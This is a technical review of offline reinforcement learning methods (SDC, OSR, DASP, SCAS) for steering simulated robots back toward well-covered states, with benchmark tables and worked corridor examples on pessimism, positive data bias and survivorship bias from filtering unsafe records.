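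On HalfCheetah and Hopper, SDC clearly doesn't just reproduce the average behavior in the log. But the Hopper result is weak evidence about state correction, because CQL has none and retains its performance nearly as well. HalfCheetah is better evidence for SDC. On Walker2d, both methods lose most of their performance by the 90 percent level. The OSR and DASP teams repeated the experiment and reported that their methods degraded less than SDC in most cases.

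The Q-value may not deserve all the credit, because a log that is 90 percent random need not be 90 percent random near any particular state. Suppose a running posture is 50 times as dense in the expert data as in the random data. In a log with 10 percent expert data, the expert's share of the records near that posture is

(0.1 × 50) / (0.1 × 50 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.85

A robot pushed slightly off its normal gait would still have mostly expert behavior to return to. SDC and OSR take their targets from the log's next steps near the agent's current position, so random data elsewhere may hardly affect them. The corridor is a harder case because good and bad outcomes follow from the same state. None of the three papers reports how much the expert and random data overlap, so we can't tell from the mixtures how well the methods could handle such states.

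### Pushing the robots

Mixtures test the quality of the data. To test recovery itself, Jiang and colleagues trained policies on medium-expert logs in the OSR experiments, then knocked the robots off course with 5, 10 or 20 steps of random actions, which they call slight, moderate and large pushes. The table shows the percentage of its normal score that each method lost.

| Robot | Push | CQL | SDC | OSR | OSR-v |
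|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | slight | 10.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | moderate | 15.3 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| HalfCheetah | large | 32.5 | 17.8 | 3.2 | 19.5 |
| Walker2d | slight | 17.8 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| Walker2d | moderate | 21.6 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Walker2d | large | 47.3 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 5.5 |
| Hopper | slight | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Hopper | moderate | 12.3 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
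| Hopper | large | 51.0 | 20.9 | 6.2 | 6.7 |

(For CQL on Walker2d under a slight push, the paper prints 47.3 percent, but its scores work out to 17.8.)

Under large pushes, OSR lost at most 6.2 percent of its performance, while CQL lost between a third and a half. This is good evidence that state correction helps a robot resume its task. However, the logs were favorable, because most of the covered states near the robot belonged to a working gait.

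The DASP team ran the same kind of test with policies trained on medium logs, which come from a partly trained controller. Calculated from Jiang and colleagues' scores, DASP's losses as the push grew were 17, 19 and 22 percent of its score on HalfCheetah, 6, 9 and 18 percent on Hopper, and 14, 16 and 18 percent on Walker2d. Their printed percentages are two to four points lower. A version of OSR with ten Q-networks lost a smaller percentage of its score in eight of the nine cases, although DASP started from higher scores and ended ahead in seven. Replacing OSR's targets with a preference for density therefore brought no clear advantage in recovery.

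Jiang and colleagues also tested OSR on starting states from a generative network trained to produce realistic states where the behavior policy would be most uncertain. OSR recovered from 69.9 percent of them on HalfCheetah, 88.8 percent on Hopper and 32.4 percent on Walker2d, while CQL recovered from 33.8, 39.1 and 12.6 percent. They acknowledge that neither SDC nor OSR can bring an agent back from a state far outside the data, and show a Walker2d robot that fails to recover after 100 steps of random actions.

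### What a return score leaves out

Most of these results are returns, meaning the total reward of an episode. A fall affects the return only by reducing that reward. A policy that never falls and scores 70 in each of 100 episodes has the same average return as one that scores 100 in 70 episodes and falls immediately in the other 30, scoring 0.

On Hopper and Walker2d, an episode normally ends when the robot falls, so a score near the expert's suggests that early falls were rare. HalfCheetah episodes don't end this way, so the same inference doesn't apply. Even on Hopper and Walker2d, the score doesn't distinguish falls caused by a bad correction from falls that the push had already made unavoidable, and it doesn't register near misses.

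The random data does not fill this gap, because random behavior performs poorly but is not necessarily dangerous. A HalfCheetah that twitches in place earns almost nothing but may be in no danger. Zhang and colleagues chose the mixtures to make valuable data scarce, and the logs have no labels for danger. The experiments on SDC, OSR and DASP do not count returns to dangerous states. Doing so would require marking the failure and dead-end states in the simulator, pushing the robot into states outside the data, and recording which kind of covered state it reached first.

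## When does staying within the data keep an agent safe?

Staying in familiar states keeps an agent safe if the log has the right properties. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) make the strongest case for this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They took logs of simulated walking robots, replaced every reward with zero, a random number or the negative of the true reward, and trained standard offline RL algorithms on them. Many of the trained robots still stayed upright, often for longer than the robots in the log, even though none of the false rewards encouraged this and the negated reward penalized every step upright.

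### Pessimism as a hidden constraint

Many offline RL algorithms are pessimistic, meaning they assign low values to whatever the data does not cover. Some subtract a penalty that grows as an action becomes rarer in the data. Others, such as ATAC and PSPI, train the policy against the lowest value estimate that roughly fits the data.

Suppose a pessimistic algorithm assigns every unlogged action a reward of −20, the discount factor is 0.9, and all logged rewards lie between −1 and 1. An agent that takes only logged actions has a value of at least −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. An agent that takes an unlogged action now has a value of at most −20 + 0.9 × 10 = −11. Staying within the log is therefore better for any logged rewards in that range, even nonsensical ones.

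Li and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let μ(s, a) be the density of state-action pairs in the log, and let c(s, a) be 1 where μ(s, a) = 0 and 0 elsewhere. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

maximize V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

where r̃ is the reward in the log, right or wrong, and V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps that policy π spends outside the support. Nobody writes this constraint into the algorithm. It appears because a pessimistic algorithm has to do well under every reward function that agrees with the log where there is data, including those that are terrible elsewhere. One of these is r̃ − λc with a large λ, and maximizing it is a standard way to enforce the constraint.

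The constraint applies to every future step, which makes it stronger than imitation. If a log stops whenever a robot falls, an imitator still copies the actions that led to the fall, because they are in the data. A pessimistic algorithm gives the state after the fall a low value, which lowers the value of the steps leading to it.

It follows as a corollary that the learned policy visits only safe states with high probability if the log covers only safe states and some safe policy stays within the log's support. "Safe" has a weak meaning because the paper does not require every logged state to have a safe action. The log may therefore contain dead ends, such as a car too close to a wall to stop, as long as it leaves out the crash. The agent avoids dead ends because every path from them eventually leaves the log.

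The second condition is the harder one to meet in a random environment, because a single unlucky transition can take the agent to a state outside the log. The corollary also assumes that the agent starts where the log's episodes start, so it gives no guarantee for a robot that someone has already pushed outside the data, which is the case state correction is meant to handle.

### Positive data bias

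Staying in the log keeps a robot out of trouble, but doing the task well requires more. Li and colleagues call the extra property positive data bias. A log is 1/ε-positively biased for a set of rewards if, for every reward r̃ in the set, any policy π that solves the constrained problem satisfies

V_r(π*) − V_r(π) ≤ ε

where r is the true reward and π* the best policy for it. A small ε means that staying in the log is nearly enough to perform well, even if the logged reward is wrong. The bias is infinite for a log produced by an optimal policy alone, because the only way to stay in such a log is to act optimally. If an expert occasionally does something terrible, the bias may disappear, since the log now covers the terrible action too.

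A log can also have this property when nobody in it is competent. In a log with a length bias, the longer episodes are the better ones, usually because the people collecting the data stop recording when things go wrong. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a grid world that contains a key and lava. Every episode in which the agent touched lava ended early, while an agent that reached the key could stay there forever. A policy that imitated the log failed, but a pessimistic algorithm trained on any of the three false rewards learned to reach the key, because that was the surest way to remain in the data.

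The bias comes from the rule for ending episodes as much as from the behavior. In 15 robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, the team marked success as a final state, which the algorithms treat as lasting forever, and cut off failures after 500 steps. With all rewards set to zero, ATAC inserted a peg in 88 percent of trials, compared with 58 percent for imitation. The original benchmark doesn't mark success as final, so every episode lasts 500 steps, and the team says that the benchmark's data has no positive bias in general.

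### Training on the wrong reward

The full study involved about 16,000 training runs with five algorithms. The table shows ATAC's scores on logs from D4RL, the benchmark that SDC, OSR and DASP also used, with average episode length in parentheses. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, but on Hopper and Walker2d it ends early if the robot falls. The medium-replay logs contain a training history, so they mix many policies, while the random logs come from an untrained policy.

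| Log | Behavior in the log | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper random | 1.2 (22) | 5.6 (79) | 22.6 (714) | 18.4 (553) | 30.5 (959) |
| Hopper medium | 44.3 (457) | 84.8 (808) | 94.0 (1,000) | 92.3 (999) | 91.5 (998) |
| Hopper medium-replay | 15.0 (197) | 101.5 (1,000) | 65.7 (905) | 77.2 (909) | 48.1 (910) |
| Walker2d medium | 62.0 (840) | 86.8 (977) | 76.6 (1,000) | 76.8 (998) | 72.7 (1,000) |
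| Walker2d medium-replay | 14.8 (276) | 85.7 (923) | 67.2 (968) | 66.5 (968) | 42.3 (817) |
| HalfCheetah medium | 40.7 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 64.4 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

On the medium logs for Hopper and Walker2d, training with false rewards did little harm, and on Hopper it even worked better than training with the true reward. These logs have a length bias, since a robot that stays upright longer also travels farther.

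On the medium-replay logs, the scores dropped but most of the robots stayed upright. The mixed behavior in these logs includes many ways to stay upright, and an agent can't learn from a false reward which of them moves the robot forward. In the clearest example, a Hopper trained with PSPI on the negated reward stayed upright for all 1,000 steps and scored 31.0, about what a Hopper earns for standing still. If safety means only staying upright, the case for staying within the data is strong.

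HalfCheetah episodes always last 1,000 steps, so their length doesn't indicate how well the agent performed. When trained with false rewards, ATAC performed close to the average behavior in the medium log but well below it in the medium-expert log, where an agent can stay within the data by following either good or mediocre behavior.

The false-reward agents did get some help from the true reward. For each log and reward, the team tried up to four strengths of pessimism and kept the one with the best true score in the simulator. Someone with only the log and a false reward could not make that choice.

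Not every algorithm showed the effect. CQL's score on Walker2d medium fell from 81.4 with the true reward to 2.0 with zero reward. But the false reward may not have caused the drop, because the team also changed the log in another way.

### The missing falls

Before training on false rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the transitions in which a Hopper or Walker2d robot falls. A final transition marks the episode as permanently over, which in effect adds a fallen state to the dataset where the robot can remain forever. They explain that without the deletion, "the agent can stay within support by falling".

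In the raised corridor, suppose the log includes the robot on the floor and someone negates the reward, so that each upright step earns −1. The corridor is now worth −10 and the floor 0. The log covers both, so the pessimistic robot falls and stays down without leaving the data. If the log instead omits the floor and each unlogged action carries a penalty of 20, the floor is worth at most −11, even if the robot could get back into the data from there, so the robot stays in the corridor. The algorithm is the same in both cases, so whether it protects the robot depends only on what the log contains.

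Deleting the falls also changed scores under the true reward. ATAC's score on the random Hopper log rose from 5.6 to 18.8, so much of its apparent gain from false rewards came from the missing falls. CQL's score on Walker2d medium dropped from 81.4 to 2.1, almost exactly the zero-reward result. Li and colleagues suggest that CQL's training becomes unstable without final states. SDC and OSR build on CQL, so deleting falls from their logs might damage the policy that the deletion was meant to protect.

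Early termination already keeps most fallen states out of the data. In a benchmark that uses it, the covered states are mostly upright, so wrongly treating all covered states as safe will rarely hurt an algorithm's performance. The Hopper and Walker2d results for state correction come from such logs, so they can't show how the same methods would behave if the log contained many fallen states.

Li and colleagues therefore recommend training on false rewards as a routine check, and propose a score for the bias of a log:

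bias = J* / max(J* − min(J_zero, J_random, J_negated), 0)

J* is the best achievable return, and the other terms are the true returns after training on each false reward. With 100 as the best score, ATAC's results give 100/8.5 ≈ 12 for Hopper medium and 100/58.6 ≈ 1.7 for HalfCheetah medium. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) uses part of this check and reports a zero-reward policy's score on each log as a baseline for learned rewards. Language models that learn from scored attempts in their prompts show a similar insensitivity to reward, which *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) attributes to imitation rather than pessimism.

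Li and colleagues warn that a log's bias may also favor behavior its user does not want, and that offline RL would then go wrong even with the right reward. By their own theory, a correct reward is enough if the log covers an optimal policy, so the warning applies mainly to logs that do not cover one. If every logged driver speeds through a school zone, the log contains no slow driving for a pessimistic agent to choose, and changing the reward labels does not add any.

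### Deleting the unsafe records

If staying within the data is safe when the data contains only safe behavior, the obvious remedy is to remove the unsafe data. Li and colleagues tested this on 16 SafetyGymnasium tasks, in which a simulated point or car has to reach goals, push objects, press buttons or drive in circles while avoiding hazards. They deleted every transition with a nonzero cost, then trained ATAC and PSPI on the rest without giving either algorithm any cost information.

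Each policy's cost was measured as a multiple of the limit, which was 34.29 per episode. ATAC stayed within the limit on nine of the 16 tasks and PSPI on six. The best specialized method for each task, which trained on the full log with its cost labels, did so on seven. This is a good result for such a simple filter, although each algorithm's settings were chosen by its results in the simulator.

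Results were much worse on the circle tasks. The last column shows CDT, a specialized method that chooses actions to fit a target for future cost.

| Task | ATAC | PSPI | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 2.79 | 2.39 | 0.69 |
| PointCircle2 | 4.45 | 2.84 | 1.05 |
| CarCircle1 | 5.51 | 5.92 | 1.73 |
| CarCircle2 | 5.96 | 5.99 | 2.53 |

Even the successes fall short of what the corollary predicts. ATAC's lowest cost on any task was 0.51 times the limit, or about 17 per episode, although its training data contained no costs. The theory assumes enough data and an algorithm that finds the best policy. With neural networks and a finite dataset, neither assumption is certain to hold.

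The PointCircle1 log contains enough safe behavior to learn from, although Li and colleagues suspect that the circle logs make safe policies hard to learn. Haroon and Fleming imitated only the whole episodes that stayed within a cost budget of 25, and the resulting policy had an average cost of 4.7. On PointCircle2, the same approach produced a policy with a cost of 44.2, and they conclude that this log has no usable safe subset.

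Imitating whole episodes also worked better in the rest of Haroon and Fleming's tests. Policies that imitated episodes within the budget were safe on 12 of 15 tasks, compared with two of 15 for policies that imitated short segments labeled as safe. On the four-legged runner, imitating the full log gave a cost of 175, and keeping only episodes within the budget reduced it to 6. Haroon and Fleming attribute the advantage to the many coordinated steps needed to avoid a hazard, which filtering by segment breaks up. This may also partly explain the problems with deleting single transitions, though Li and colleagues used different algorithms.

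Training only on episodes that stay within the budget does not guarantee a safe policy. Across a larger set of 20 tasks, imitators trained on such data were unsafe on three. Haroon and Fleming blame copying errors and episodes that were only just within the budget.

### Lucky escapes

There is a deeper problem with filtering, which more data and better copying would not solve. In the corridor example, the log contains ten visits to the edge, of which we can suppose that five led back to the corridor and five to the floor. If a filter deletes every transition that starts or ends on the floor, only the five escapes remain, and an algorithm that learns values from the filtered log will conclude that the edge always leads to the corridor:

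V(edge) = 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

The edge's true value is 5.5, but its estimated value now equals the corridor's, even though a robot that goes to the edge still falls half the time. If the first step at the edge gave a slightly higher reward, say 1.1, the edge's estimated value would be 10.1 and the robot would go there every time.

Pessimism can't correct this, because the filtered log covers the edge and every next state it shows for the edge. The proof of the safety corollary assumes that logged next states come from the true dynamics, P(s′|s, a). After filtering, they come from P(s′|s, a, no fall), which gives falls zero probability.

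Changing the filter to delete only the transitions that start on the floor avoids the error in this case. The five falls from the edge then stay in the log, and they lead to a state with no further data. A pessimistic algorithm gives that state a low value, so the edge is worth at most 5.5. A cost filter deletes different transitions depending on whether the cost label refers to the state where a step began or the state where it ended.

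This is a form of survivorship bias, and Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, analyze it for agents that imitate trajectories with a desired outcome. They prove that such an agent can reliably reproduce the outcome only if

P(next state | history, outcome) = P(next state | history)

where the history includes the actions so far. In other words, knowing how the episode ended must not help to predict what the environment did along the way. At the edge, the robot returns to the corridor with probability 0.5, but with probability 1 in episodes without a fall, so the condition fails.

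Paster and colleagues give the example of a gambling task with three actions that are equally common in the log. One always gives a reward of 1. Another gives 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. A third of the trajectories that earned 1 come from this gamble, so an agent that imitates those trajectories averages (1/3) × (−2.5) + (2/3) × 1 = −0.17, however much data it has. CQL learned from the full log, including the losses, and chose the reliable action. Paster and colleagues add that the problem does not show up in the usual benchmarks, such as D4RL's walking robots, because they are nearly deterministic.

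*medR* (2026) points out that a robust patient in intensive care may survive poor treatment, while a very sick one may die despite good treatment, so keeping only survivors' records would make some harmful treatments look safe.

Dropping the whole failed episode is common but does not help either. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, removes every trajectory over its cost limit before training. Suppose that robots in the corridor log never fall after reaching the corridor. The filter then keeps 30 episodes in which the robot went to the corridor and five in which it went to the edge and escaped, so the edge's estimated value is still 10.

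How much harm this does depends on what the agent learns from the filtered log. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that imitating successful episodes exactly cannot lower the success rate. If Q(s, a) is the probability of success after an action and V(s) the probability under the behavior policy π_b, the imitator's policy is

π(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · Q(s, a)/V(s)

so it takes each action more often if that action succeeded more than average. Applied to the corridor example, with success defined as never falling, the behavior policy succeeds 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 35 percent of the time. The imitator goes to the corridor in 30/35 of cases and to the edge in 5/35, and falls in half of the latter, so it succeeds 93 percent of the time.

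That is a large improvement, so filtering by outcome can be useful even in a random environment. But the guarantee is for imitation, and an agent that maximizes values learned from the same 35 episodes has no reason to prefer the corridor and may fall half the time. The imitator's remaining 7 percent is also luck that it can't reproduce. Russo shows that a stricter definition of success can make things worse. If only exceptional returns count, the filter favors volatile actions that do badly on average but occasionally do very well.

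### What to delete instead

A filter avoids the bias if it keeps or deletes all the outcomes of an action together. If the log shows a fall from the edge, the filter also has to remove the times the agent was there and did not fall. Cutting the last few seconds before each fall is not enough, because the successful passes through the same states remain.

Deleting whole states, on the other hand, removes too much. In the corridor example, 60 of the 100 transitions from the logged state s end on the floor, so a rule that removes every state from which someone fell would remove s. But s is safe, because the robot can choose the corridor from there. The filter should delete only the actions at s that lead to the floor.

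With continuous states, no action occurs twice in the same situation, so someone has to decide which records are similar enough to judge together. If the groups are too small, a dangerous action that happened to end safely is grouped alone and passes the filter. If they are too large, the filter removes safe states as well as dangerous ones, and an agent outside the data has fewer places to return to. If every logged path to the goal passes along the edge, removing the edge leaves no policy that can reach the goal while staying within the data.

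## How does value-aware correction choose where to return?

Value-aware state correction trains an agent to prefer the better states in the log instead of deleting the bad ones. The leading example is SCAS, by Mao and colleagues. They worry that under SDC and OSR, an agent that returns to a covered state may still do badly, because most covered states lead to little reward if mediocre controllers produced the data.

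### Trading value against familiarity

Let N(s′|s) be the probability that s′ came next after s in the log. SDC's transition model U estimates the same distribution. Mao and colleagues look for a new distribution, N*, that leads to better next states but stays close to the log:

maximize α · E[V(s′)] − KL(N*(·|s) ‖ N(·|s)), with s′ drawn from N*(·|s)

The first part grows as N* moves toward high-value states. The KL divergence grows as N* departs from the log, and the constant α sets how much departure a unit of value is worth. The problem has an exact solution:

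N*(s′|s) = N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′)) / Z(s), where Z(s) = Σ N(s′|s) · exp(αV(s′))

To see why, put any other candidate distribution q into the objective and rearrange:

α · E_q[V(s′)] − KL(q ‖ N) = log Z(s) − KL(q ‖ N*)

The term log Z(s) doesn't depend on q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when its two distributions are equal, so the best q is N*.

N* multiplies each probability in N by a positive number, so it has the same support as N. If a state never followed s in the log, N* gives it zero probability, however high its estimated value. This is useful because value estimates are least reliable for states outside the data. But N* also gives some probability to every state that followed s in the log, however bad that state is.

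For two next states, the formula gives

N*(s₁|s) / N*(s₂|s) = N(s₁|s) / N(s₂|s) · exp(α(V(s₁) − V(s₂)))

α sets how much a state's value counts relative to its frequency. At α = 0.5, a state with a value two units higher than another's counts as if it had come up 2.7 times as often.

### The corridor with values added

In the raised corridor, the log's shares for the corridor, the edge and the floor were 30, 10 and 60 percent, and their values were 10, 5.5 and 0. At α = 0.5, the three products are

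corridor: 0.3 × e⁵ = 44.5

edge: 0.1 × e^2.75 = 1.56

floor: 0.6 × e⁰ = 0.6

Dividing each by their sum, 46.7, gives the new shares. The table shows them for several values of α. The falls column also counts the half of the robots at the edge that fall one step later.

| α | Corridor | Edge | Floor | Falls | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 60% | 65% | 3.55 |
| 0.1 | 51.3% | 10.9% | 37.8% | 43% | 5.73 |
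| 0.5 | 95.4% | 3.4% | 1.3% | 3% | 9.72 |
| 1 | 99.6% | 0.4% | 0.01% | 0.2% | 9.98 |

At α = 0 the exponential is always 1, so the target is the log's mixture of states, as in SDC and OSR. At α = 0.5 the floor is twice as common in the log as the corridor, but the corridor's value is 10 higher, which multiplies its share relative to the floor's by 148. This large improvement comes entirely from the reward, which happens to stop when the robot falls.

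The right α depends on the scale of the reward. If each upright step earned 0.1 instead of 1, the values would be 1, 0.55 and 0, and the same α of 0.5 would give shares of 40, 11 and 49 percent. The floor would again be the most likely destination, even though the robot and the danger had not changed.

### Turning the target into a training rule

SCAS uses N* the way SDC uses the log's original next states. It trains the policy so that its predicted landing place from the noisy state ŝ matches N*:

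minimize E[KL(N*(·|s) ‖ M(·|ŝ, π(·|ŝ)))]

M is again the dynamics model. Only the average of −log M over next states from N* depends on the policy. This equals the average of −log M over the dataset, with each next state weighted by exp(αV(s′))/Z(s). The dataset's pairs (s, s′) are already samples from N, so Mao and colleagues can use them directly and don't need SDC's second model.

Z(s) is hard to estimate, so they replace it with exp(αV(s)). Each logged step then has the weight

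w = exp(α(V(s′) − V(s)))

Steps that gained value get a weight above one, and steps that lost value get a weight below one. The replacement changes the total weight of each starting state but not the relative weights of its next states.

When states are continuous, each logged state usually has only one logged next state, so the comparison is between the next states of neighboring logged states. A network outputs similar actions in similar states, so when nearby logged steps lead to different next states, the steps with larger weights have more influence on the policy.

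The weight resembles the one in advantage-weighted regression, which imitates logged actions in proportion to exp(αA(s, a)), where the advantage A measures how much better an action is than the policy's usual choice. The advantage includes the reward for the step itself, whereas w compares only the states before and after. If two actions lead from s to the same state, but one scrapes a wall on the way and incurs a penalty of 5, both steps have the same w. SCAS can account for the penalty only through the Q-values, which it uses in a separate term.

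Two more simplifications make the method practical. The policy outputs a single action, not a distribution over actions, and the dynamics model predicts a single next state. The log-probability then becomes a squared distance, and the full objective for the policy is

maximize (1 − λ) · E[Q(s, π(s))] − λ · E[w · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖²]

The paper's equation has a plus sign before the second term, which would train the policy to land as far as possible from the logged next states. The minus sign is correct, because the log-probability of a point under a Gaussian falls as its squared distance from the center grows.

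Training goes as follows.

1. Fit M to the logged steps by minimizing its squared prediction error.
2. Draw a batch of logged steps and update Q on them in the usual way.
3. Add noise to each s in the batch, compute the policy's action at ŝ, and use M to predict where it leads.
4. Compute w for each step from the current Q-values, with V(s) = Q(s, π(s)).
5. Adjust the policy to raise Q at the clean states and reduce the weighted distance at the noisy ones.

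Steps 2 to 5 repeat for a million rounds, with a policy update in every second round. The policy update treats the weights as constants, so the policy can't reduce its loss by changing them. Mao and colleagues use α = 5, λ = 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.003 on every benchmark task. They rescale the Q-values in the first term so that the same λ suits every task.

### What the simplifications change

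When the logged next states lie far apart, minimizing the average squared distance to them can send the policy to a state in between, because the point with the lowest average squared distance is their mean. Suppose the corridor, the edge and the floor lie at positions 0, 1 and 2 on a line. With α = 0, the mean of the logged next states is 0.3 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.6 × 2 = 1.3. The policy goes to the edge, which is the closest of the three places to this mean but the one the log visited least. With α = 0.5, the weighted mean is 0.06, and the policy goes to the corridor. Value weighting therefore also helps by moving the target close to one good outcome instead of leaving it between good and bad ones.

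Mao and colleagues also cap w at 50 to keep training stable. At α = 5, a step that gains 0.78 in value reaches the cap, and a step that loses 0.78 has a weight of 0.02. With their discount factor of 0.99, a steady reward of 1 per step has a total value of 100, so 0.78 is a small difference. On many tasks, the weight probably keeps logged steps that gained value and almost entirely removes those that lost it.

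The cap can briefly give good and mediocre destinations the same weight. If the robot in the corridor example still follows the logged behavior, V(s) = 1 + 0.9 × 3.55 ≈ 4.2. The corridor and the edge both exceed this by more than 0.78, so each visit to either has its weight capped at 50. As the policy improves, V(s) rises above 5.5, a step to the edge becomes a loss, and its weight drops toward zero.

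If an episode ends at a fall, no logged step starts from the fallen state, so training never adjusts that state's value. But the weight w of the step into the fall depends on it. The published equations have no special case for final states, so unless an implementation adds one, for example by setting their value to zero, that value is whatever the Q-network outputs.

### Unfamiliar actions and lucky outcomes

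SDC and OSR rely on CQL to keep the policy from choosing unlogged actions with inflated values. SCAS doesn't need CQL, because its correction term has this effect on its own. Mao and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, the policy that best satisfies the term at a logged state is

π*(a|s) = π_b(a|s) · exp(αV(M(s, a))) / Z(s)

where M(s, a) is the state that action a leads to. An action that the behavior policy never took in s has zero probability. In a random environment the formula no longer holds, but they prove that the best policy still uses only logged actions.

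Experiments on Hopper and Walker2d logs support this. When Mao and colleagues removed CQL from SDC and OSR, the learned Q-values exploded early in training, while those of SCAS stayed close to the returns its policy earned in the simulator. Dropping CQL also removes the penalty that can make a safe but rare action look worse than a fall. Rarity still counts against an action in SCAS, but a large enough difference in value outweighs it.

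Using only logged actions does not guarantee choosing the best one, though, and in a random environment the value-weighted target can favor a gamble. Suppose that from s the robot can walk to the corridor, which is worth 10, or leap for a platform worth 15. The leap succeeds half the time and otherwise ends on the floor, so it is worth 7.5 on average. The log contains both actions equally often. At α = 0.5, the products are

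platform: 0.25 × e^7.5 = 452

corridor: 0.5 × e⁵ = 74

floor: 0.25 × e⁰ = 0.25

The target therefore puts 86 percent of its probability on the platform, so the policy that best fits the target leaps 86 percent of the time. That policy falls in half of its leaps and earns less on average than one that always walks.

This mistake resembles survivorship bias in filtered logs. N* reweights outcomes as if the robot could choose them, when it can only choose actions. The failed leaps are still in the log, but their low value gives them almost no influence on the target.

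The separate Q term works against this error because the Q-value of the leap averages over both outcomes. The practical version of SCAS also behaves differently from the theory here, because its model predicts a single next state and so can represent a leap only by its average landing place. D4RL's robots are nearly deterministic, so scores on them provide little evidence about how SCAS handles actions with uncertain outcomes.

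### Looking beyond the next step

SCAS can only choose among the next states logged near s. If every logged step from that neighborhood leads to a low-value state, N* divides its probability among low-value states. This is hard to notice from the weight w, because w measures only the change in value. In the corridor example, a robot that stays on the floor has w = exp(α(0 − 0)) = 1, the same as a robot that stays in the corridor.

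*RAD* searches more widely. It keeps a database of states from expert trajectories, each with the discounted sum of rewards that followed it. When the agent needs a target, RAD

1. finds the stored states most similar to the current one,
2. follows each of their trajectories forward for a limited number of steps,
3. keeps the states on those stretches whose return is close to the best one found, and
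4. picks the state with the most remaining steps in its trajectory.

A network then estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach the target, and a generative model generates a path to it. The agent takes the first action on that path. This method plans toward a specific good state several steps away, whereas SCAS improves one step at a time.

Each return in RAD's database comes from a single trajectory rather than an average over possible outcomes. A lucky escape from the edge of the corridor can therefore mislead RAD just as a filtered log can. The last step of the selection relies on a length bias, so unless episodes end at a fall, it doesn't favor robots that stayed upright.

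Other work gives the agent more freedom in how it reaches a good covered state. *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) restricts learning to states in the dataset but not to logged actions, and uses forward and inverse dynamics models to estimate which of those states the agent can reach. SCAS offers some of the same freedom at noisy states, where it allows any action that the model predicts will lead close to the logged next state. This freedom matters because a robot that someone has just pushed may need an action that nobody took in normal operation.

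*Beyond Penalization* (2026) tries to separate helpful unfamiliar actions from harmful ones. It detects unfamiliar actions by measuring how badly a diffusion model (a generative model that learns to remove noise) reconstructs them. In a check on 10,000 logged states, the unfamiliar actions it labeled beneficial had higher Q-values than those it labeled detrimental. But the learned critic predicted these Q-values, so the check shows only that the labels agree with the critic and doesn't measure how well the actions turned out.

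### Does the value weighting help?

The most direct evidence comes from experiments in which Mao and colleagues changed only α, training SCAS with values of 0, 0.5, 1, 5 and 10. At α = 0, SCAS is plain state correction. The tests included four of the harder AntMaze tasks, in which a simulated four-legged robot must walk through a maze and is rewarded only at the goal. On all four, SCAS needed a large α to perform well, and 5 worked best. Performance fell at 10, which Mao and colleagues attribute to noisier training.

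The reward in these mazes helps explain the pattern. Mao and colleagues subtract 1 from the reward at every step, so the value of a position depends on how many steps remain. A hundred steps from the goal, moving one step closer raises the value by 0.99⁹⁹ ≈ 0.37. At α = 0.5, that step's weight is about 1.2, barely more than the weight of a step that goes nowhere. The weight rises to about 6 at α = 5 and about 40 at α = 10, so at α = 10 a small part of the log dominates training.

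These results show that value weighting improves the policy, but they don't show that the improvement comes from better recovery. The correction term also acts at states with almost no noise, where it trains the policy to imitate the log when α = 0 and the log's better steps when α = 5. Imitating the better steps would help even an agent that never left the data. When Mao and colleagues removed the Q term by setting λ to 1, SCAS still did well on most tasks, so the correction term helps the policy learn the task as well as return to the data.

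Without noise, SCAS scored lower and corrected the agent less reliably from OOD states, though it still kept the agent from leaving the data. With a noise standard deviation of 1, scores dropped sharply on every task tested. SCAS uses 0.003, which is tiny because it rescales most datasets to a typical spread of about 1 in each dimension. It therefore trains on states barely outside the data, and any recovery from farther away depends on how well the networks generalize.

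### Benchmark scores

Mao and colleagues compared SCAS with SDC, OSR and other methods on 12 logs of walking robots and six AntMaze logs. They tuned SDC and OSR for each log but used the same setting for SCAS on all of them. The table shows the total score for each robot. IQL is a standard offline method that has no state correction and avoids evaluating unlogged actions.

| Method | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | All walking robots | AntMaze |
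|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAS | 194.5 | 345.2 | 270.2 | 810.1 | 410.8 |
| SDC | 181.5 | 262.5 | 270.6 | 714.6 | 289.2 |
| OSR | 153.7 | 186.7 | 266.2 | 606.7 | 185.2 |
| IQL | 191.4 | 260.3 | 267.1 | 718.8 | 392.4 |

(Small differences between the robots' sums and the totals are due to rounding.)

SCAS's totals are clearly higher than SDC's, but on the walking robots most of its lead comes from Hopper, and the two are level on Walker2d. About 28 points of the Hopper lead come from the log of an untrained policy, where SCAS scored 31.4 and SDC scored 3.1. Standing still earns roughly 31.4, so SCAS probably learned from that log to stay upright but not to hop. That is useful for a robot that must not fall, but it isn't what the score is meant to measure.

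AntMaze is better evidence that choosing among covered states matters, since SDC and OSR score far below SCAS there. But IQL, which does no correction, comes within 18.4 points of SCAS in total over six mazes, or about 3 points per maze. So much of the gap between SCAS and the older correction methods may reflect how well each method learns the task from mixed data.

A second benchmark, NeoRL, uses logs from more cautious controllers, which cover a narrower range of states. SCAS scored 548.7 in total, and MOBILE, the best of the other methods, scored 546.5. The lead again came from Hopper, where SCAS was 58.5 points ahead. It was 56.3 points behind on the other two robots combined.

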